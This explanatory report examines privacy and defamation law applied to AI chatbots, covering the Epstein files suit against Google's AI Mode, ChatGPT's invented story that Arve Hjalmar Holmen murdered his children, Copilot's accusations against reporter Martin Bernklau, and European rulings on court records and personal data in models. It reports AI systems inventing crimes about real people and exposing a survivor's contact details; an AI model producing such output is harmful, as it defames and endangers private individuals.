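To win against the government under the Privacy Act of 1974, the plaintiffs must show that the department acted intentionally or willfully. Their lawyers point to officials' promises of "maximum transparency" and allege that the department chose to release the files quickly and retract the mistakes later. They also suspect retaliation against survivors who had demanded the files. The public statements they quote are better evidence of haste than of revenge, and Congress had set the short deadline. The complaint asks for at least $1,000 per person, or about $100,000 for 100 survivors.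 Even that minimum requires proof of financial loss, because the Supreme Court held in 2004 that plaintiffs must prove some actual damages to receive it, and in 2012 that emotional distress does not count as actual damages. Survivors whose main injury is fear may therefore depend on their claims against Google and xAI.

### What could have prevented the answer

The alleged harm came from retrieval. AI Mode cited documents that the department had released only weeks earlier and described their contents. Filtering Google's training corpus would have made no difference, because the model could retrieve information about Doe without having been trained on it. Filtering still matters for later models, because people have copied the Epstein files widely and those copies could end up in training data.

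Doe's lawyers propose excluding particular pages, masking survivors' contact details, and adjusting AI Mode so that general questions about Epstein do not produce victims' names. The last measure would not have stopped the quoted answer, because the question already contained her name.

| Measure | Effect on the alleged answer | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| De-indexing the pages Doe reported | AI Mode could no longer retrieve those pages | Copies at other addresses |
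| Blocking withdrawn documents at every address | AI Mode could not retrieve known copies on any site | Excerpts and retyped passages |
| Masking contact details in answers | The answer would lack her email address and the link | Her name and its connection with Epstein |
| Declining to confirm whether a private person is a victim or appears in the files | The answer would confirm nothing | Any search results shown beside it |

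De-indexing is the simplest step, and Google already has procedures for it. Europeans have a legal right to it in some circumstances. But Doe would have to find and report each new copy, and every search would expose her to the material again. De-indexing a page also removes everything else on it from search results, which may include evidence about people who helped Epstein.

Blocking the withdrawn documents themselves would spare her most of that work. The department could give search companies a list of the withdrawn documents' numbers, or digital fingerprints that identify matching files. Pennsylvania's courts already send out similar lists of cleared criminal cases. The department would have to share the list in confidence, because anyone who had saved the original release could use it to find the victims. It would also need to supply properly redacted replacements, so reporters could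 still search the rest of each document. Blocking every website that hosts the files would be easier, but it would make AI search much less useful to people investigating Epstein's associates.

Masking email addresses is easy. If AI Mode had masked those of private individuals, a stranger could not have emailed Doe with one click, but the answer would still have connected her with Epstein.

A chatbot that refuses to confirm that someone is a victim must give the same refusal about people who are not victims. Suppose a manager asks about three employees. If the chatbot replies that two of them are not victims and declines to discuss the third, the manager can infer that the third is a victim. American intelligence agencies avoid this problem by neither confirming nor denying that certain records exist, whether or not they do. A chatbot would likewise have to decline to answer about every private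 person, except perhaps survivors who have chosen to speak publicly.

If that rule applied to everyone in the files, it would also protect politicians and businessmen whose dealings with Epstein the Act was meant to expose. A chatbot can discuss well-documented conduct by public figures without confirming that a private individual appears in the files. The difficult cases are people who are neither famous nor known to be victims, such as an assistant who booked flights. A model can't tell just from her name on an email whether she helped Epstein, was abused by him, or both.

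## False convictions: Arve Hjalmar Holmen and other people wrongly described as criminals

Jane Doe 1 is suing over accurate details that Google's AI Mode allegedly took from real documents, while Arve Hjalmar Holmen's complaint is about a false claim. Holmen is a Norwegian whom nobody has ever accused of a crime, but when he asked ChatGPT "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?", it replied that he had murdered two of his children.

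### An invented murder case

noyb's *Complaint* (2025) quotes the answer in full. noyb is a privacy group in Vienna that represents Holmen. According to ChatGPT, two boys aged 7 and 10 had died in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. A court had convicted Holmen of murdering them and of trying to murder his third son, and had sentenced him to 21 years in prison. The answer added that the case had shocked the nation.

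Some details in the story were true. Holmen comes from Trondheim and has three sons, and the gap between their ages is close to the one in the story. Such details could convince a neighbour or colleague who knows a little about him that the whole story is true.

ChatGPT may have learned these facts or guessed them. Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities, and about one in eight families with three children has only boys. Many people have asked chatbots about themselves, and those whose answers match their lives most closely are the most likely to complain. One could check by asking the same model about hundreds of invented Norwegian names and counting how many it placed in Trondheim or described as murderers. Nobody appears to have published such a test on the version Holmen used.

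### The accuracy complaint

noyb took the case to Datatilsynet, Norway's data-protection regulator, on 20 March 2025. Norway applies the GDPR, the EU's main data-protection law, although it is not an EU member. Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate. It also requires controllers to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. noyb asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune its model, and suggested a fine.

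Holmen had already complained to OpenAI and received what noyb calls a "template-answer". OpenAI also warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes. In *AI hallucinations* (2025), noyb's lawyers reply that a company cannot escape a legal duty by announcing that it does not meet it. That is a good answer to the disclaimer, but it doesn't settle which steps to ensure accuracy are reasonable. The GDPR judges accuracy in light of the purpose for which a company uses the data. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT's purpose is to produce plausible text, but that would be hard to defend because ChatGPT answers factual questions about named people.

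By the time noyb filed the complaint, ChatGPT had begun searching the web when users asked who someone was, and it no longer called Holmen a murderer. noyb attributes the improvement to the search feature, but OpenAI had also changed the model, which may have contributed. DLN News (2025) reports that a couple of later searches for his name produced other false statements, though it gives few details.

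noyb had tried to keep the case out of Ireland. The GDPR usually gives cross-border complaints to the regulator in the country where a company has its main European office, and OpenAI's is in Dublin. noyb argued that the Dublin office mainly handled sales and that the real decisions came from San Francisco. Ireland's Data Protection Commission nevertheless became the lead authority by June 2025. noyb still listed the complaint as pending 20 months after filing, with no new entry in its log since that June.

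### The court reporter whom Copilot called a criminal

Martin Bernklau covered trials in Tübingen, in southern Germany, for decades. In 2024 he typed his name and town into Microsoft's Copilot to see how his articles were doing online. According to heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*, the chatbot replied that a 54-year-old man of that name had confessed in court to abusing children. It also described him as an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a man who cheated widows. These descriptions matched defendants in cases he had covered. Copilot also gave his real address and telephone number and, on request, directions to his home.

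The authorities turned down Bernklau's criminal complaint because they could not identify a real person as the author. The accusations disappeared after a Bavarian data-protection official contacted Microsoft, but they came back about three days later. According to a German television report, in a transcript hosted by the video-translation company alugha, Microsoft referred the broadcaster to its terms of use, which rule out liability for Copilot's answers.

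By late September Microsoft had given Copilot a fixed reply about Bernklau that explained the error and stated that he was innocent. This is better than the accusation, but people who ask about him without having heard the false story will now learn of it. Ibrahim (2026) reports in *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes* that Bernklau's attempt at legal action initially failed.

### How a name can become attached to a crime

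The computing lecturer Simon Thorne offers an explanation in Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024). Bernklau's name appeared for years beside accounts of abuse, violence and fraud. A model trained on those articles would learn that words about crime often accompany his name, and would produce them when someone asked about him.

In an invented example, an article with the byline "By Jonas Reuter" begins "A 54-year-old man from the Calw district confessed on Tuesday". German newspapers usually withhold a defendant's full name, so the reporter's may be the only full name on the page. After training on hundreds of such articles, a model is more likely to produce words such as "confessed" and "abuse" after Reuter's name. The word "By" may be the only evidence that he is the reporter, and it does little to help the model predict the rest of the article. When a user asks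 who Reuter is, the model may say that he committed similar crimes. If Bernklau's articles looked like this, the custom of withholding names to protect defendants may have contributed to the accusation against him.

Public evidence shows that Copilot made the accusations and that Bernklau had covered similar cases. Thorne presumes that the articles were in the training data, but he did not test the model. His explanation accounts for the choice of crimes better than for the mistake about Bernklau's role, since language models can usually tell a reporter from a defendant. Copilot may instead have retrieved the articles. Bernd Korz, alugha's founder, told the broadcaster that Copilot combined results from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, with ChatGPT. If Bing supplied extracts without clear bylines, Copilot could have made the mistake while summarising them.

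Holmen's case is harder to explain, because no one has identified a text that connects him with a killing. News reports of murdered children follow a familiar pattern, and a model can fill that pattern with any name. A report reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations* suggests that ChatGPT invented the story because its data contained nothing about him. That fits the improvement after ChatGPT gained web search, but it does not explain why the invented story involved murder rather than something ordinary.

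### Why OpenAI could block a birth date but not correct it

In an earlier complaint, filed with Austria's regulator in April 2024, noyb said that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI replied that it could block the data on certain prompts but could not correct it. According to heise online, OpenAI said a block would affect all information about the person, including what was accurate. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* records that this complaint also went to Ireland, where a complaint-handling unit took it up in January 2025. It was still pending in late 2025.

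A clerk can correct a birth date in a customer database by editing one field, but a language model has no such field. Its answer comes from weights that also affect answers about other people, and Staufer found that the answer can change with the wording of the question. A developer can fine-tune the model on the right date, but must then check that the correction works in other wordings and has not made related answers worse.

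To make a model describe Holmen accurately, OpenAI would have to train it on more facts about a private man and his children. He may prefer a model that has no information about him and responds accordingly when asked.

Even finding the relevant training data is difficult, as another Irish case shows. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) describes a person who asked OpenAI in June 2023 for a copy of all their personal data used in training. OpenAI replied that its training data was not indexed by person, and that it could search for a specific identifier, such as a verified email address, but would not find every passage about the person this way. It found no instances of the complainant's email address and promised to filter their verified data out of future training runs. The regulator asked whether the complainant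 was still dissatisfied, received no reply, and treated the matter as settled.

A search like that would not help Holmen much, because his email address does not appear in the false story and the story may not appear in the training data. Thorne suggests that a permanent fix for Bernklau would require removing his byline from the articles. This would deny him credit for his work as a journalist in order to stop a chatbot from attributing other people's crimes to him.

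### Are invented statements personal data?

The accuracy rule covers only personal data, which the GDPR defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. In their October 2026 article *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, Jansen and Per Meyerdierks argue that an invented statement's status as personal data depends on whether it appears fictional or factual.

Fiction is the clearest example of invented claims that arguably should not count as information about a real person. If a user asks for a crime novel with a villain called Arve Hjalmar Holmen, the villain's 21-year sentence is not obviously information about the man in Trondheim. A name alone may also fail to identify anyone, since a false claim about "Anna Hansen" could refer to hundreds of Norwegians or to none.

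But a false statement can still be personal data. The GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, which would be pointless if inaccurate statements were never personal data. European regulators also said in a 2007 opinion that information need not be true to count. ChatGPT presented the story about Holmen as a biography, in answer to a question about a real person, and correctly included his home town and three sons. The story looks factual under Jansen's test, and the true details help to identify him.

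If OpenAI relied on its warning not to treat answers as facts, that defense would exempt nearly everything ChatGPT writes about anyone, because the same warning accompanies its correct answers. A regulator could also find that the answer was personal data without settling the separate dispute over whether the model stores any.

### Defamation suits in the United States

American law has no general accuracy rule like the GDPR's, so people usually sue for defamation. They must typically show that the defendant communicated a false and damaging statement about them to somebody else, and was at least negligent. Holmen would struggle to show that the statement reached somebody else. ChatGPT gave its answer to Holmen himself, as a lawyer points out in *A man filed a complaint against OpenAI saying ChatGPT falsely accused him* (Smith, 2025). The GDPR has no such requirement, which makes it more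 useful to someone who discovers a false story before anyone else does.

OpenAI won the first American case to produce a detailed decision. A journalist, Fred Riehl, had asked ChatGPT about a real lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely told him that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of defrauding the group and embezzling its money. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial. According to Quinn Emanuel (2026), the judge held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, because Riehl knew that ChatGPT could fabricate information. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* explains that Walters also admitted that the statements had not harmed him. He could not show the fault that the law required, either.

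*Walters v OpenAI* was unusually favourable to OpenAI because the only reader was a sceptical journalist. A rental agent who reads that an applicant has a conviction may choose someone else. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) says England might produce a similar result on Walters's facts, because claimants there must show serious harm to their reputation.

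The activist Robby Starbuck has got further against Google. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), a Delaware judge refused on 24 July to dismiss his suit over 22 statements that Google's AI products allegedly made between August and October 2025. One was that he had a 2001 conviction for assault, and another was that he had shot a man in the leg and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment. Google did not contend that the statements were true. It said publicly that the claims mostly concerned errors in Bard, its older chatbot, that it had addressed in 2023 (PPC Land, *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*), but the 22 statements all date from 2025.

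As a public figure, Starbuck must prove "actual malice", meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. A private person would usually need to prove only negligence. Starbuck's best evidence may be two letters that Google's legal department received on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before all 22 statements. Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the answer to Riehl would probably be false. If Starbuck's letters identified the false claims, Google will find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen later repetitions.

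The ruling only allows the suit to proceed. The standard in Delaware at this stage is whether success is possible, and Judge Adams had to accept the allegations in the complaint. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI admitted giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users. That figure is poor evidence because the chatbot may have hallucinated it too, but Google's usage records could confirm or refute it. Adams declined to consider Google's disclaimers because the complaint did not include them. Adams also did not decide whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google had assumed, for this motion only, that it can.

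Some suits concern distortions of real information rather than pure invention. *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (The Volokh Conspiracy, June 2026) counted the eighth and ninth American suits over AI output. Both allege that summaries overstated the accusations in real documents. In *Battle v. Microsoft*, the plaintiff complained that AI search had merged him with a convicted man who had a nearly identical name. The case went to arbitration, so it produced no ruling on whether Microsoft was responsible.

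### A stricter ruling in Munich

German law may offer people like Bernklau more recourse than his failed criminal complaint suggests. In Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment* (2026), two publishers obtained a preliminary injunction against Google over AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. The summaries associated the publishers with scams and subscription traps. Google had cited a law firm's warning that was about other companies and did not mention the publishers.

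The court held Google directly liable because Google had created a new statement instead of just displaying other people's pages. Google argued that users could follow the links and check. The judges replied that users' ability to disprove a statement does not generally excuse whoever made it, and that Google could itself compare its summaries with their sources. They also noted that the publishers could not sue the websites, because none of the websites had made the false claim.

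This first-instance ruling concerns companies, to which the GDPR does not apply. The court relied on the right of personality, a German protection for reputation that individuals also have, so someone in Bernklau's position could use much of the same reasoning. The Munich judges expected Google to check the answer, while the Georgia judge gave weight to the reader's reasons for doubting it.

### Would removing crime reports prevent these errors?

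Filtering court and crime text out of a training corpus would affect these cases differently, depending on where the false connection arose.

| Case | Real text behind the error | Probable mistake | Likely effect of filtering the training corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernklau | His trial reports | Reporter confused with defendant | Helpful if the model learned the link in training, useless if Copilot retrieved the articles |
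| Battle | Pages about a man with a similar name | Two people merged | Little, if the search engine supplied the pages |
| Munich publishers | A warning about other companies | Warning applied to the wrong companies | Little, because Google cited a retrieved page |
| Holmen | None known | Crime invented for a real name | Little, unless the filter removed crime stories in general |

Removing all crime stories would be drastic, and a model would still learn from novels how murderers' biographies sound. A partial filter could make the problem worse. If a developer removed court judgments but kept news reports, the corpus would lose many acquittals but keep the arrests. If a filter masked defendants' names but left reporters' bylines, more reporters would, like Bernklau, be wrongly described as having committed the crimes they covered.

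*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examines facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. It shows that a well-calibrated model fresh from pretraining should have an error rate on these facts at least roughly equal to the share of them that appear exactly once in its training data. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth wrong. Filtering that cuts a fact from ten copies to one could therefore increase errors about it.

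That result concerns models that answer anyway. Kalai and colleagues also argue that common tests encourage guessing, because a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know". For a private person like Holmen, rewarding "I don't know" answers would probably do more good than keeping millions of court files in the training data. The files would contain nothing about him, and a model does not look anything up in its training data before it answers. A developer could leave court files out of training and still let the model retrieve them to check its answers. The Munich case shows that a model can also misread the text it retrieves.

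No published experiment appears to have measured how filtering training data affects false accusations. Researchers could train two otherwise identical models, one with court and crime text and one without, much as Wei and colleagues controlled the training data of their Hubble models. They could then ask both models about invented people, court reporters, acquitted defendants and people who share a name with a convict. Filtering might reduce false accusations against reporters while making answers about acquitted defendants worse, and a single average error rate would hide the difference.

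## What European data-protection rulings say about public records and AI models

Arve Hjalmar Holmen's complaint relies on the GDPR's accuracy rule, which would not help him if ChatGPT's story were true. Other parts of the GDPR restrict the use of accurate information, even after a court or a newspaper has published it. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), has applied these rules to search results, driving records and convictions. None of those cases involved a language model, but they are the best guide to what an AI company may do with a European court record.

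### Criminal and sensitive data

Under the GDPR, a controller needs a legal basis to use personal data, even if the data are public. AI developers usually rely on "legitimate interests", which requires them to weigh their reasons against the interests of the people concerned. Two kinds of data get extra protection.

Article 9 prohibits the use of data about matters such as health, sex life, religion and political opinions, unless an exception applies. One exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, says in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that the person must have intended, by a clear affirmative action, to make the data accessible to the general public, so being available online is not enough. Carol Denby gave a court her doctor's letter to answer her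 husband's accusation. If she had done this in a European country with open court files, it would be hard to argue that she meant to tell the public about her depression.

The CJEU has also held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them when it collects them, the prohibition on processing sensitive data covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive, unless an exception applies. Read literally, this would cover almost any web crawl. The EDPB mentions the ruling, but its opinion does not cover the use of sensitive data in AI models, so developers have no agreed answer from regulators on one of their biggest legal problems.

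Under Article 10 of the GDPR, organisations may process data about criminal convictions and offences only under the control of official authority, or where EU or national law authorises the processing and provides safeguards. Only an official authority may control a comprehensive register of convictions. A company that trains on crawled judgments or crime reports has no official authority, so a legitimate interest would not be enough by itself. The company would also need a law that authorises the processing.

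### Search results about old prosecutions

In 2014 the CJEU held that people can ask a search engine to remove certain links from the results for their name, even if the linked page is lawful and stays online. The case concerned a Spaniard whose name still brought up old newspaper notices about the auction of his property to pay debts.

*GC and Others v CNIL* (2019) extended this de-indexing right to the most sensitive data. Four people had asked Google to remove links from search results for their names. One link led to articles about a man's sentence for sexually assaulting minors, and another to coverage of an investigation into a politician. The French regulator, CNIL, declined to take action against Google, and the four went to court.

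The CJEU held that the restrictions on sensitive and criminal data apply to search engines too. Full enforcement would require Google to check every page before listing it. The judges avoided this by limiting Google's responsibility to the link it displays after a search for someone's name. According to the CJEU's press release *The prohibition on processing certain categories of sensitive personal data* (2019), the restrictions therefore take effect when the person asks for removal. Google must then decide whether the link is strictly necessary for other users' freedom of information.

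For old criminal proceedings, Google must consider factors such as the seriousness of the offence, the outcome, the time that has passed and the person's role in public life. Even if a link stays, Google must rearrange the results to reflect the current legal position, with pages about that position at the top.

This would help someone like Dale Whitcomb, whose mugshot remained public after the charge against him was dismissed, only if a page about the dismissal had survived the expungement. A chatbot that answers in one sentence also has no list to rearrange, so the nearest equivalent would be for it to report the outcome along with the arrest, or to mention neither.

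De-indexing also has a territorial limit. In a second case between Google and CNIL, the CJEU held that EU law requires search engines to remove results only from their versions for EU countries, according to Digital Watch's *The Court of Justice of European Union decided on the right to be forgotten*. If courts treated chatbots the same way, a company might have to withhold an old conviction from a user in Paris but not from one in Chicago.

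### A driver's penalty points and a contestant's past

The CJEU has been stricter with public bodies that release records than with search engines, which link to pages that others have already published.

Latvian law required the road safety authority to disclose any driver's penalty points to anyone who asked, without requiring a reason. Companies could obtain the data for re-use. A driver known as B challenged the law, and in *Latvijas Republikas Saeima* (2021) the CJEU ruled in B's favour. Latvia classed the offences as administrative, but the court treated the points as criminal data because they served to punish drivers and could add up to a driving ban.

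The judges accepted road safety as a legitimate aim, but found that Latvia had not shown it needed to publish drivers' penalty points, since it had less intrusive ways of making roads safer. Publication could also stigmatise drivers. The judges held that drivers' rights outweighed both public access to official documents and freedom of information, according to the CJEU's press release *EU data protection law precludes Latvian legislation* (2021). For the same reasons, the authority could not supply the points to companies that would republish them.

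Three years later the court applied this reasoning to another court's files. Endemol Shine Finland, a television production company, orally asked a Finnish district court whether a person involved in a competition it was running had a criminal record. When the district court refused, the company argued that the GDPR did not cover a spoken answer.

In *Endemol Shine Finland Oy* (2024), the CJEU held that disclosing information aloud counts as processing under the GDPR if the information comes from a filing system, such as a court's register. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, people could easily evade the law simply by speaking. The CJEU also held that courts may not give conviction data to just anyone in the name of public access. National law must require the requester, whether a company or a private individual, to establish a specific interest.

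In contextual integrity terms, the judges made the reason for a request part of the transmission principle. A chatbot that answers questions about named people without asking why does not apply that condition. The ruling binds courts, not chatbot makers, but the judges' concern about stigma applies equally to a chatbot's answers.

This protection also limits open justice. A Finn who suspects that local judges go easy on prominent families may now have to give a reason for a request that used to need none. The officials who decide which reasons are sufficient can refuse critics of the courts as well as people who are merely curious.

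According to the law firm Setterwalls (2026), Sweden's Labour Court relied on the Finnish case when it ruled in 2026 that the GDPR did not apply to a manager receiving and reading an extract from an employee's criminal record. A manager who pasted the extract into a chatbot could not use the same defence, because the GDPR covers automated processing even if the data are not part of a filing system.

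### Selling convictions online

Sweden has a strong tradition of open records. The company Legal Newsdesk Sweden relies on it to run Lexbase, a database where anyone can pay to look up people who have been the subject of criminal proceedings. A man known as ND, who was convicted in January 2011, asked the company to erase his data. It refused, and the judgment against him stayed online until February 2024, when the company removed it under its own storage policy. ND sued for 300,000 kronor, about €26,000.

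Lexbase had a certificate that gave it constitutional protection for free expression. Under Swedish law, the certificate overrode the GDPR and left ND with only defamation law, which offers little help to someone who really was convicted.

On 9 July 2026 the CJEU rejected this arrangement in *ND v Legal Newsdesk Sweden AB*. It held that member states may grant exemptions from the GDPR in the name of free expression only for journalism and for academic, artistic or literary work. Even then, they may not take away the GDPR's remedies, which include complaints to a regulator and compensation, and leave people with only defamation law to rely on.

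The judges also defined journalism more closely than before. Journalism can be online and paid, and it can cover convictions. But the publisher must edit the material, or at least follow an editorial policy, and must also verify the facts and comply with the profession's ethical codes. Lexbase did not appear to do these things, but the Swedish court has to check whether it did.

An AI company that trained on the same judgments would also struggle to qualify, because its crawler collects pages without an editorial policy and nobody verifies them. A service like Courtsdesk has a better argument, because the CJEU did not rule out supplying court documents exclusively for journalists' use. British courts no longer have to follow new CJEU rulings, but they may take them into account.

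### Does a trained model contain personal data?

When a chatbot retrieves a judgment and summarises it, the system plainly processes personal data. Whether a model's weights contain personal data is less clear. If they do, people may be able to demand access to the data or its erasure, and companies need a legal basis to store or share the model.

Hamburg's data-protection authority, HmbBfDI, argued in its discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that large language models do not store personal data. Its example is the German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" (Mia Müller has lied). A model processes the name as the fragments "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". In training, it learns that "ller" often follows "Mü", which is a pattern in German rather than information about Müller. A vehicle identification number, by contrast, is designed to identify one car and, through it,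 the owner.

The same argument would imply that a paper file about Müller is not about her, because the individual letters in it do not identify her. The test should be whether someone can get the information back out.

On that point HmbBfDI has a better argument. Under EU law, a means of identification counts only if someone is reasonably likely to use it. The authority argues that extracting training text usually takes expertise, time and access to the original data to check the results, and that it may be illegal. This is convincing for Nora Feld, whose unpaid rent appears in one docket entry, but not for Victor Hale, the councillor whose arrest 500 news sites reported, because a user could probably learn about the arrest by asking the model an ordinary question.

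In *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models as Personal Data*, Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) dispute the view that models contain no personal data. They argue that the format of data does not matter, since a photograph stored as a JPEG can identify someone even though nobody can read the file's bytes. They reject the Danish regulator's comparison of models to statistical reports, because users cannot type a name into a statistical report and get facts about that person. They also argue that data can be personal even if they are partly wrong.

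Their fourth reply is an experiment in which they altered the weights of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, so that it completed a sentence about the US president's last name with "Macron" instead of "Trump". An unrelated answer about the Eiffel Tower did not change. They take this as evidence that the fact was in the weights. But when they asked about the president in different words, the model still produced "Trump", which shows how hard it is to erase a fact completely. The experiment also cannot show that models store facts about ordinary litigants, because it tested a fact about one of the most famous people in the world.

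The law firm VISCHER takes a middle position in *Language models with and without personal data*. It treats the prompt as the means of identification, so whether a model contains personal data depends on how likely someone is to use such a prompt in a particular application. In July 2025, Germany's federal data-protection commissioner (BfDI, 2025) said that models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim, which is in tension with Hamburg's position.

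The EDPB had by then rejected a general answer to whether AI models trained on personal data are anonymous. It considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining the personal data of anyone in the training set is insignificant, both by direct extraction from the model and through intentional or unintentional queries. The assessment must take into account all the means reasonably likely to be used. Regulators should consider the cost and time an attack needs, and may expect more testing of a model that anyone can download than of one that only employees can use. A model built to answer questions about people in its training data cannot count as anonymous.

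This is a better test because it depends on what someone can recover. But the words "any person" make it very strict. A general model that can describe Hale's arrest without searching the web would fail, even if it had retained nothing about millions of other people. The GDPR would then apply to the model, but that would not mean the model contains data about Feld that anyone could find and erase.

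| Question | HmbBfDI | Nolte and colleagues | EDPB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the weights contain personal data? | No | Yes, if people can reasonably extract such data | It depends on the model |
| Can someone demand erasure from the model itself? | No, only from a system's inputs and outputs | Yes, in some circumstances | Possibly, if the model is not anonymous |
| Can unlawful training make later use unlawful? | No | Sharing or using the model needs its own legal basis | Yes, unless the model is anonymous |

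The last row matters to a business that buys a model. If a law firm licenses a model from a developer that trained it unlawfully, HmbBfDI would hold only the developer responsible for the training. The EDPB expects the firm to make appropriate checks first, including where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a violation. Regulators can order a developer to delete unlawfully used data and, where proportionate, the model itself. But if the developer makes the model truly anonymous, the earlier violation should not affect its later use. That gives developers a reason to remove personal data, but it could also let them keep benefiting commercially from data they had no right to use.

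### Legitimate interests in three steps

Suppose a company in Lisbon plans to train a chatbot to answer questions about tenancy law, using 200,000 published judgments and a list of evicted tenants that it has scraped from a landlords' website. To rely on legitimate interests, it must pass the EDPB's three-step test.

The interest must first be lawful, clearly described and real, not speculative. The Board accepts a conversational assistant as an example of such an interest, so the company should easily meet this requirement.

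Next, the company must need the personal data for that purpose and have no less intrusive way to achieve it. The list of evicted tenants fails this test because, unlike the judgments, it does not explain tenancy law. The tenants' names in the judgments may fail it too, since a model can learn when a landlord may keep a deposit without learning whose deposit it was. The Board suggests replacing real names with fake ones where a text's personal details are irrelevant to the training.

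The company must then weigh its interests against the tenants'. The Board's factors include how private the data are, what harm could follow, whether the people are children or otherwise vulnerable, and whether they could reasonably have expected this use. A tenant who went to court in 2009 probably expected the other side, the judge and perhaps a reporter to read about the case. The judgment being public counts in the company's favour, but neither that nor a paragraph about AI in its privacy policy settles the matter.

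If the balance goes against the company, safeguards can change the result. The company could exclude especially intrusive websites, wait between collecting the data and using them so that people have time to object, or filter the chatbot's answers. Measures that the GDPR requires anyway, such as collecting no more data than necessary, don't count at this stage. If some judgments mention a tenant's conviction for assaulting a landlord, Article 10 also applies, and passing all three steps would not be enough.

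### Meta in Cologne and OpenAI in Rome

In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to block Meta's plan to train AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram in the EU. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer organisation, had asked for an urgent order to stop it. The court found that Meta had a legitimate interest and no less intrusive alternative that would be equally effective. Users could object or make their posts private, and Meta had said it would leave out identifiers such as names, email addresses and postal addresses.

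Posts often contain sensitive facts about other people, such as a friend's illness. Relying on *GC and Others*, a case about search engines, the court held that the prohibition in Article 9 took effect only once the friend asked for removal. That makes large-scale training legally possible, but the comparison with search engines is weak. The friend can search for their own name and see which links Google displays, but has no similar way to discover that a post about the illness is in a training corpus.

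The Cologne decision also gives only limited support for training on court records. The court made it after a quick assessment in urgent proceedings, and it does not bind other courts. Meta could notify its users directly and offer them an objection form, whereas a defendant named in a crawled judgment usually has no relationship with the AI company and gets no notice.

Italy's regulator, the Garante, was stricter with OpenAI, announcing a €15 million fine in December 2024. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024), the Garante found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, and had not been open enough with users. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online.

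The Court of Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. According to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close*, the court decided the case almost entirely on procedural grounds. When ChatGPT launched in 2022, OpenAI had no establishment in the EU, so the Garante could investigate it. Rijo's *Italian court annuls €15M OpenAI GDPR fine on jurisdictional grounds* reports that the judge held that the Garante lost its jurisdiction once OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary in 2024. The GDPR's rules on cross-border cases then gave Ireland's regulator the lead role, as they did with Holmen's complaint.

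The ruling therefore does not establish that OpenAI trained ChatGPT lawfully. Before the court released its reasons, a commentator for the Cross-Border Data Forum wrote that the fine might be disproportionate but that the violations were "difficult to contest on the merits". If other courts agree with the Rome court, a company could take a nearly finished investigation away from one regulator by opening an office in another country.

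The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to settle some of these disputes by amending the GDPR. The proposal would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, with safeguards and an unconditional right to object. It would also add an exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that remain in a training set despite a developer's efforts to keep them out. Developers who found such data would have to remove them or, if that took disproportionate effort, keep them out of the model's outputs. The proposal becomes law only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on a text. The new exception applies only to Article 9, so it would not remove the problem with criminal convictions, which fall under Article 10.

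### Public information in California and Canada

California's Consumer Privacy Act takes almost the opposite approach, since its exemption for government records would cover most of Carol Denby's file. The original 2018 exemption did not apply if a company used the data for a purpose incompatible with the one for which the government kept the record. Legislators removed that condition in 2019, before the act took effect. If they had kept it, people could have argued that the exemption did not cover chatbot training, because courts keep divorce files for other purposes.

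California's position on models, however, is closer to that of Nolte and colleagues than to Hamburg's. Since 2025 the act has stated that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. A Californian may therefore have rights over a private fact that a model has memorised, unless it came from a public docket.

Canadian law exempts companies from needing consent to use personal information in court records only if the use relates directly to the purpose for which the information appears there. In 2017 Canada's Federal Court held that this exemption did not cover Globe24h, a Romanian website that copied Canadian court and tribunal decisions, let search engines index them by name and charged people to remove them quickly. An AI developer has a more respectable aim than Globe24h, but it would still have to explain how training a general chatbot relates directly to the purpose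 of a court file.

A 2025 ruling in Alberta shows the risk of defining public information too narrowly. Clearview AI had scraped photographs from the web to build a facial-recognition tool, and the province's privacy commissioner ordered it to stop. Alberta's rules exempted publications such as magazines, books and newspapers from the consent requirement, but the commissioner did not extend this exemption to ordinary web pages. The judge held that requiring consent for everything else online violated freedom of expression, partly because the requirement would also apply to ordinary search engines. He widened the exemption but upheld the order against Clearview because the company's purpose was not reasonable.

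### Should the law regulate outputs instead of training?

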